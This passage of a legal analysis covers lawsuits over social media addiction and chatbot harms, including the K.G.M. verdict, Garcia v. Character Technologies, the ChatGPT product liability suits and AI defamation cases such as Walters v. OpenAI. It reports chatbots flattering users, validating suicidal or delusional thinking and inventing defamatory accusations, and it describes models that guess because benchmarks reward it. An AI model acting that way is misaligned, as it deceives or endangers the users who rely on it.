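The first plaintiff in the state cases to reach trial was Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian whom court papers identify as K.G.M. She said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and blamed them for her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as defendants.

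On 25 March 2026, jurors answered yes to all seven questions about Meta on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). Two concerned design:

- Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
- Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The other five concerned warnings. The jury found that Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way, and that users would not realise this. It also found that Meta had failed to warn them adequately, that a reasonable platform would have done so, and that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm.

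The jury held Google liable too. It split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on the damages and how to divide them, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case, so one more dissenter on damages would have blocked the award. Jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta and 30 percent from Google. They also found that both companies had acted with malice and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, which brought the totals to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under a consumer protection statute.

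Kaley won on negligence, and Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims more than two years earlier. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) therefore overstated the verdict by calling it the first jury finding that social media apps should be treated as defective products.

### How Kaley's lawyers argued causation

Kaley had to show that the defendants' conduct was a substantial factor in causing her illness, but it did not have to be the only cause or even the main one. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. Someone whose depression has several causes can meet this test if the defendant's conduct was a real contributor.

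Much of the evidence was about Kaley's own habits. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received, couldn't concentrate in class and withdrew from her friends and family. She said she constantly compared herself with other people and used beauty filters to improve her appearance. Her lawyers unrolled a 35-foot collage of selfies she had posted to Instagram, many of them filtered. Internal Meta documents helped show that such use was foreseeable. According to one memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

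Meta and Google offered another explanation for her illness, pointing to medical records indicating emotional and physical abuse at home. They also stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. This evidence exposed a serious weakness in her case and may be part of why two jurors disagreed. But the substantial-factor test let the other ten accept that the abuse and the apps could both have contributed.

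The harder problem was separating the effects of design from the effects of content on one person. An infinite feed can't hold anyone's attention without content, and when Kaley compared herself with other people, she did so through photographs they had uploaded. Meta argued in its post-trial motion that she was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

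Kuhl rejected this on 9 June 2026 and refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. In a ruling quoted by MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She was deciding whether a reasonable jury could have reached that conclusion, and a judge who reads the trial record differently could disagree. The conclusion is more convincing for autoplay and notifications than for the ranking of posts, which has no effect unless the posts differ.

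A second bellwether case showed how much causation depends on the individual plaintiff. In July, days before jury selection, a Florida minor identified as R.K.C. dropped his claims against Meta without payment. He had already settled with the other three companies. Meta said he had opened his accounts about six months before suing and had averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook, according to the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026). Jessica Nall, a technology litigator, told the newspaper that a plaintiff with such light use might need to point to harmful content to explain an injury, which would make Section 230 relevant again. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that the next Los Angeles trial ended in settlements around jury selection, the last of them with Snap.

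### The evidence on social media and mental health

Throughout Kaley's trial, the companies insisted there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. Researchers have argued for years about whether it does, although the two sides' estimates of the average effect are closer than one might expect.

Sceptics point out that social media use predicts little about a teenager's well-being. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health* (Ferguson, 2024) combined 27 experiments, many of which asked people to cut down their use, and found an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations,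 which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had pooled breaks of a single day, which might mostly produce withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks. The objection is reasonable, but the better long experiments also found small effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid adults to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who left for one week, those who left Facebook improved their emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and those who left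 Instagram by 0.04.

Some of the strongest evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early expansion. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, which let Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (*Social Media and Mental Health*, 2022) compare students who had access with those who didn't yet. Access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This is almost exactly the size of the average effect that Ferguson treats as indistinguishable from zero. Braghieri and colleagues consider it a substantial harm because they measured it more precisely and it reached so many people.

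During the years the study covers, Facebook had no infinite scroll or autoplay, and it introduced its News Feed only at the end. Braghieri and colleagues suggest that students became unhappy by comparing themselves with their peers. The study supports the claim that social media can cause depression, but it does little to show that the features Kaley's lawyers attacked cause it.

Research on compulsive use fits her case better. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,285 children for about four years. Those whose social media use became increasingly addictive were roughly twice as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those with low addictive use. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour. The study is observational, so distress may have driven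 some of the compulsive use.

A few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small. An average decline of 0.085 standard deviations could mean that everyone became slightly worse off, or that one user in twenty declined by 1.7 standard deviations and nobody else changed. Nobody can tell from the average which of these happened, or which group Kaley belonged to. The science made it plausible that Instagram could contribute to an illness like hers, but the jury's finding that it did rests mainly on her testimony, the expert witnesses and the companies' documents.

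### Why Kaley could recover for psychological harm

Kaley was in no physical danger and saw nobody hurt, so she would probably have received nothing under the rules that barred recovery for Alan Carlisle, the overworked railway employee. Several features of her case help explain the different result.

California's civil code makes people generally responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and Kuhl allowed the claims to proceed as ordinary negligence. The plaintiffs as a group alleged eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal behaviour as well as depression and anxiety, so their claims did not look like claims for hurt feelings. The verdict form referred only to "harm", so jurors did not have to decide whether depression counts as a bodily injury.

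Meta also had a closer relationship with its users than defendants have with plaintiffs in most cases of pure distress or financial loss. The accountants in *Ultramares* did not know who would rely on their certificate, whereas Meta had an account for each user, data on their behavior and internal research on how children responded. Kaley was a child when the harm began and was allegedly addicted, both of which weakened any argument that she had chosen the risk. An adult who merely felt worse after an evening on the app would lack these advantages.

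But the two judges' rulings on duty came from trial courts and do not bind other courts. A court in a state that keeps the zone-of-danger rule could accept every fact in Kaley's case and still hold that the companies owed her no duty to protect her from depression alone.

### What an appeal could undo

Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July 2026 and YouTube followed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both appeals are pending. Goldman, a law professor who has disagreed with the design rulings since 2023, told the Daily Journal that he was putting little weight on any bellwether result until the appeals courts ruled.

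If the California Court of Appeal holds that Section 230 covers all the disputed features, Kaley will lose the award, and most of the state cases will probably fail too. A ruling that the statute protects only the recommendation algorithm could also undo the verdict, because the jury answered a single question about the "design or operation" of Instagram, and nobody can tell whether it blamed notifications, infinite scroll or the algorithm. The court might then have to order a new trial in which jurors consider only the other features.

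The failure-to-warn finding may be easier to defend, because Meta could have warned parents about compulsive use without removing or rearranging any posts. The companies argue that Section 230 covers failure to warn too. They could also persuade the court that the evidence of causation was too weak, or that free speech law protects the way they arrange posts. The court could overturn the punitive damages separately, because California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, a higher standard than for the rest of the claim. That would halve the award but leave the negligence finding in place.

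A decision for Kaley would bind California's trial courts but not Rogers, who must follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of federal statutes. The Ninth Circuit will consider the question only after a final judgment in one of the federal cases, and the next school-district trials in federal court do not begin until 2027. The U.S. Supreme Court could settle the question for both the state and federal cases, but in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) it disposed of a claim over YouTube's recommendations without deciding whether Section 230 protected them.

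## Do the same theories work against chatbots?

Section 230 protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the law is probably much less useful to OpenAI than to Meta. Chatbot companies have mainly argued instead that a chatbot is not a product, which would rule out strict liability, and that the First Amendment protects its output as speech. The fullest ruling on either argument came in May 2025, in a case against Character.AI that ended in a settlement.

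### Product or service?

American courts apply strict liability to people who sell defective products and negligence to people who provide services. A patient hurt by a faulty pacemaker can sue the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. If the surgeon fitted it badly, the patient has to prove that a competent surgeon would have done better. If a court treats a chatbot user's claim as one about a service, the user has to prove carelessness but can still win, as Kaley did against Meta after Judge Kuhl threw out the product claims.

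Strict liability can also change what evidence a jury hears. California bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. Someone hurt by the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 could therefore use OpenAI's withdrawal of the update as evidence of a defect, but not of negligence. Federal courts exclude such evidence for both purposes.

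A chatbot fits neither category well. It runs on the company's own computers and delivers words, and courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. People use chatbots in both ways. Discussing Stoicism with ChatGPT is something like reading a book, while asking it whether two medicines are safe together is closer to consulting a chart.

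### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) concerned the death of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. He used Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months and fell in love with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. He withdrew from his family and quit the school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot.

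Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied it with computing power and later rehired the founders. Part of her complaint was about a proxy goal. She alleged that the company used Sewell's personal data to hold his attention so that it could collect more data for its models.

In an order filed on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, before the parties had exchanged evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app had harmed Sewell.

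Conway treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver sued over the design of the driver's app. The alleged defects in Character.AI included the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. She accepted that the conversations themselves may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the app's design had made them possible.

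The mannerisms are the difficult item on that list because removing them changes what the chatbot writes, whereas a company can check ages without altering any conversation. Garcia's examples included characters that wrote "Uhm" and "Heh". If a habit of writing "Uhm" counts as design, a habit of agreeing with the user arguably does too. Conway did not have to decide that, and a stricter judge could treat both habits as expression.

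The judge also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it, and Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers. The judge found this sufficient even though the company had not taken charge of Sewell the way a hospital takes charge of a patient. Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, partly because Sewell's only contact with the app was through a screen, and partly because any outrageous conduct was directed at him while his mother was absent.

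In January 2026, news broke that the defendants were settling with Garcia and other families. Calvert (2026) notes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the settlements leave three questions open: whether chatbots are products, how a plaintiff can prove what caused a suicide, and whether chatbot output is protected speech. The settlements also ended the prospect of an appeal, so Conway's order remains one trial judge's view, which other courts may follow or ignore. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's could be giving plaintiffs false hope.

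### When is a chatbot's design defective?

Even if a chatbot is a product, a plaintiff has to show that something is wrong with its design. California's tests come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can use either:

- **Consumer expectation.** The design is defective if the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
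- **Risk against benefit.** Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost in money and usefulness.

Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

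The first test suits only fairly obvious failures. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Drivers know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but they don't know how its wheel assembly should behave in a complicated crash. A chatbot that assures a paranoid user that strangers are following him seems to be an obvious failure of this kind. Months of mild flattery are harder to judge by this test, especially since Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to like it.

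Weighing risk against benefit is a better way to examine a model tuned for approval, because the plaintiff can point to what else the developer could have built. For someone hurt during the April 2025 update, the obvious alternative is the previous version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored within days. But a person hurt in July 2025 would be complaining about a model that OpenAI offered after withdrawing the update, so they would need to propose a different alternative.

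One proposal would be to stop training on users' thumbs-up ratings, but this is risky because OpenAI's experts could cite two studies to argue that the change would not have prevented the injury. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their small models was present before preference training. When Williams and colleagues filtered bad conversations out of the training data, their model learned another way to get approval. OpenAI could also cite Bhattacharjee and colleagues to argue that people often prefer agreement when it is correct.

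A plaintiff may do better to propose a safeguard that works regardless of how the model was trained, such as ending a conversation about self-harm or passing it to a person. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* have an argument of this kind. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and already used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If so, OpenAI can hardly call the safeguard infeasible. It could still argue that cutting people off in a crisis would leave some of them worse off, and a jury would have to weigh that harm against the safeguard's benefits. A safeguard that acts only on signs of crisis would have little effect on other users, whereas making the model less agreeable would change it for everyone.

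### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Calvert's summary, they allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, validated his most destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death and points to problems he already had. It also says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and deepen a user's despair in the next, so both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, and a jury would have to decide which messages mattered.

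Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. In their filings in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), all eight plaintiffs attribute their injuries to GPT-4o and to features that allegedly made people psychologically dependent on it. These include its memory of personal details, its human-like manner, its tendency to prolong conversations and its "heightened sycophancy". The plaintiffs claim strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligence, and violations of California's law against unfair business practices.

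On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve suits into a single proceeding, No. 5431, over the objections of the Raines and another plaintiff. He recommended San Francisco as the site and paused every case until a judge was assigned to manage them. The pause covered challenges to the complaints, so OpenAI could not yet ask a judge to rule that ChatGPT is not a product.

The proceeding has since grown to 19 suits, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reported four more private suits on 14 October, the same day that eight state attorneys general sued the company. One of the four is by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had persuaded his son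 that a person of good character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 1 December 2026). By that date, no reported ruling in the proceeding appeared to have addressed whether ChatGPT is a product or whether the plaintiffs' claims are legally sound.

Other suits over deaths and physical injuries are in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had wanted the federal court to defer to the related state litigation, so the ruling did not address the merits of the claims.

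Several families have sued OpenAI over shootings by ChatGPT users. In April, Michigan Public (2026) reported on seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account but did not alert the authorities. Later suits allege that public relations officials overrode safety staff who wanted to report the account. OpenAI disputes this description of its decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help plaintiffs elsewhere.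 The alleged failure to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter has little to do with what OpenAI trained its model to do.

### Psychological harm without death or injury

Survivors brought three of the original eight suits. Allan Brooks, 48, alleges that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder. Hannah Madden, 32, and Jacob Irwin, 30, allege delusions and suicidal thoughts. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued in October 2026 over what their lawyers at Tech Justice Law call "AI-induced psychosis". No court appears to have ruled on a motion to dismiss in any of these plaintiffs' cases. *Garcia* survived such a motion, but it was a suit over a death, and no suit against a chatbot company over psychological harm alone is known to have done so.

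The survivors' claims are legally weaker, however badly ChatGPT behaved. The classic statement of strict product liability, section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, covers "physical harm" to a person or their property. The Restatement is a summary of case law written by lawyers, and many states, including Florida, have adopted this section. In a court that read those words strictly, Brooks would have to persuade the judge that ChatGPT is a product and also argue that a delusional disorder is an illness of the body. That argument is medically respectable, but courts have not settled the question.

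Negligence has a similar limit. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that a person can recover for distress alone if the defendant had taken on a duty concerning their emotional condition, or had broken some other duty, usually in a way that threatened physical injury. OpenAI sold a general assistant and will deny taking on a duty concerning users' emotional condition. But if the plaintiffs in the death cases can show that GPT-4o's design put users' lives at risk, Brooks can argue that the same design threatened him too, even though he survived.

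He would probably do worse in Florida, which still requires some physical impact before most plaintiffs can recover for negligently caused distress. If Sewell Setzer had had the same conversations but survived with lasting depression, the duty that Conway recognised might not have helped him.

Causation is easier to investigate with a chatbot than with a social media feed, because the company cannot blame other users' posts and a transcript can show a delusion growing as the chatbot endorses it. But no one can tell from the transcript whether the delusion would have grown anyway, and someone in early psychosis may talk to a chatbot more because they are already ill.

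A court quickly helped one person whose alleged harm was mainly harassment and fear. Edelson PC's complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that the plaintiff's former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her while it fed his delusions about her. Its first claim is negligent entrustment, the tort of giving something dangerous to someone likely to misuse it, such as a car to a drunk driver. In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order covered only that user and did not require OpenAI to change the model.

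### Is chatbot output protected speech?

Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, argues that the Constitution protects what chatbots write. If he is right, most tort claims over chatbot output would fail unless the plaintiff could show incitement, which requires speech intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Almost nothing a sycophantic model writes would meet that definition. In an earlier essay for the American Enterprise Institute, he warned that denying this protection would deter companies from developing generative AI.

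Precedent supports this position. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that the First Amendment has defeated similar suits against other media for decades. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music.

In *Garcia*, Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words assembled by a language model are expressive. Conway relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether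 a platform that leaves decisions to an AI system is still making its own expressive choice.

This reasoning is incomplete because Barrett's question is about the speaker, and Conway had just accepted that the company could rely on the rights of listeners. A reader can learn from an explanation of the French Revolution, or find it moving, whether or not a person wrote it. A law that banned chatbots from criticising the president would look like censorship to most people, and a court that said chatbot output was never speech would have trouble explaining why it looked that way.

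Garcia's lawyers reply more narrowly in Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the core issue is whether the model is a defective product. This argument works well for claims about age checks but poorly for claims about sycophancy. How much weight a developer gives to approval ratings is an engineering decision, but it affects users only through the model's words, just as a feed's ranking affects them only through posts. A jury that found the weight defective would therefore be saying that ChatGPT should have written something different.

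A better reply is that a chatbot's output can be speech and still give rise to liability. Doctors can be liable for careless advice and fraudsters for their lies, though both are speech. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road, and the driver died. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defense in a few lines. The appeals court in *McCollum* distinguished that case partly because the station had been urging particular listeners on in real time, which a recorded song does not do. A chatbot also responds to a particular user in real time, so it is much more like the radio station than the song.

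*Weirum*, however, helps the bereaved families more than it helps Brooks, because the court was concerned with speech that leads to physical injury. The Supreme Court has protected speech more strongly when the only injury is distress. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a dead marine's father had won a multimillion-dollar award against a church that picketed his son's funeral. An appeals court set the award aside, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision, mainly because the church's signs addressed matters of public concern. A private conversation about whether a user is losing his mind is not a matter of public concern in the same sense, so *Snyder* would not necessarily defeat Brooks's claim. But OpenAI's free speech defense is strongest against a claim like his, which asks a court to hold a company liable for words that hurt nobody physically.

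## What remedy is there when an AI system defames or manipulates someone?

Defamation law compensates people for false statements of fact that damage their reputations, even without physical injury. Language models produce such statements partly because their developers reward them for guessing. A chatbot can also steer someone into a bad decision without stating anything false, and no established tort covers that.

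### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to both main stages of training. Some facts in the pretraining text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so knowing some of them doesn't help a model work out others. For such facts, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth wrong. People with only a passing mention online are therefore probably at more risk of false statements than celebrities are.

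Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance, even if the model is guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Accuracy on these tests is a poor proxy for honesty, because a model that always guesses will outscore one that knows just as much but admits when it doesn't know.

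Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring. A test would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score from answering then becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

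The paper identifies an incentive but does not measure how much of any commercial model's guessing that incentive explains. Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that training on their judgments passes this preference on to the model. Developers also cannot eliminate hallucination, since every language model hallucinates on some inputs, according to a proof described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026).

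However, they can apparently reduce guessing a great deal. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, also reports how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A model with a low rate is not necessarily useful. In early September, the lowest rate on the firm's *AA-Omniscience* results page was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines most hard questions.

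### What a defamed person has to prove

Details vary by state, but a defamation plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about them, and was at fault. Each of these elements is hard to apply when a language model wrote the statement.

In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than the plaintiff. Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot's answer is written for one user, and usually nobody else sees it. Many people discover a false statement by asking a chatbot about themselves, which does not count as publication. The company's logs may show who else received the statement, but the plaintiff normally gets access to them only after a judge lets the case proceed.

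Private individuals suing for defamation usually have to show at least negligence. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the decisions that followed it, public officials and public figures have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to prove that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. With a chatbot, no employee wrote the statement, and probably none read it before the user did.

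Many states presume damage when someone falsely accuses another person of a crime. But under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a plaintiff who relies on that presumption in a matter of public concern must prove actual malice. Without that proof, they need evidence of actual harm, such as a cancelled contract. If a chatbot falsely told an employer that a job applicant was a criminal, the applicant would have a good claim in principle, but might never learn why the employer turned them down.

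### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, brought the best-known American case. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the facts. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after he kept trying, it produced a summary in which Walters, described as the foundation's treasurer, was accused of embezzlement. The real lawsuit did not accuse Walters of anything, as Riehl worked out within an hour and a half.

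Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case continue in January 2024 without giving reasons. In May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

The judge held that ChatGPT's summary had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had responded that it could not read the document, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Riehl did not believe the accusation.

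Cason also found no evidence of fault. Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut an OpenAI expert who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew the system would produce false statements. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability. She classed Walters as a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice, which he failed to do.

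Finally, Walters had admitted under questioning that the summary did him no harm, which rebutted any presumption of damage. He could not get punitive damages, partly because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a correction first, and he had never asked OpenAI for one.

The American Enterprise Institute published a comment welcoming the ruling because it encourages companies to be open about their products' flaws. But a general warning does not tell the reader which sentence is false, and a newspaper could not escape liability by printing one on its front page. Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers are enough, this whole category of lawsuit is "moot". Riehl was also unusually well informed because he sat on the foundation's board. An employer checking a stranger's record would have much less reason to be suspicious.

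A Munich court gave such warnings far less weight on 28 May 2026, when it held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google argued that users knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges found that nothing in the overview itself indicated that it was unreliable, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal.

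The ruling on negligence may be a bigger obstacle for American plaintiffs than the one on disclaimers. Goldman observes that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard a court would judge it by. But that comparison is less favourable to OpenAI now than it was in 2025, since one Google model guesses on 4 percent of the questions it can't answer and one OpenAI model guesses on 59 percent. Three of the four researchers who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, so a plaintiff could use the paper to argue that the company knew about the incentive and about a possible fix. This would avoid Cason's objection, because the plaintiff would be criticising a particular training choice rather than the decision to release a chatbot at all. OpenAI could reply that the recall test is weak evidence about statements concerning named people, and that a more cautious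 model would also withhold some correct answers.

### The suits against Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, has evidence of lost business, which Walters lacked. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, its sales staff noticed cancellations in late 2024, and former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. There had been no such suit. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though the chief executive assured them that the claims were false.

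The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers this case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. Those losses are purely financial, but the limit that defeated the lender in *Ultramares* does not apply, because defamation law has long compensated businesses for lost customers. Wolf River has estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that it had missed the 30-day deadline and sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts.

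Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements its AI tools had produced, including accusations that he had committed rape and shot a man in the leg. Google said he had deliberately misused the tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone the statements misled, according to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*.

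Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July. Google had agreed to assume, for this motion, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, and argued only that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. Adams distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled after seeing evidence, including evidence of the warnings Riehl received. In Delaware, a case survives a motion to dismiss if the plaintiff could conceivably succeed, which is a very low bar.

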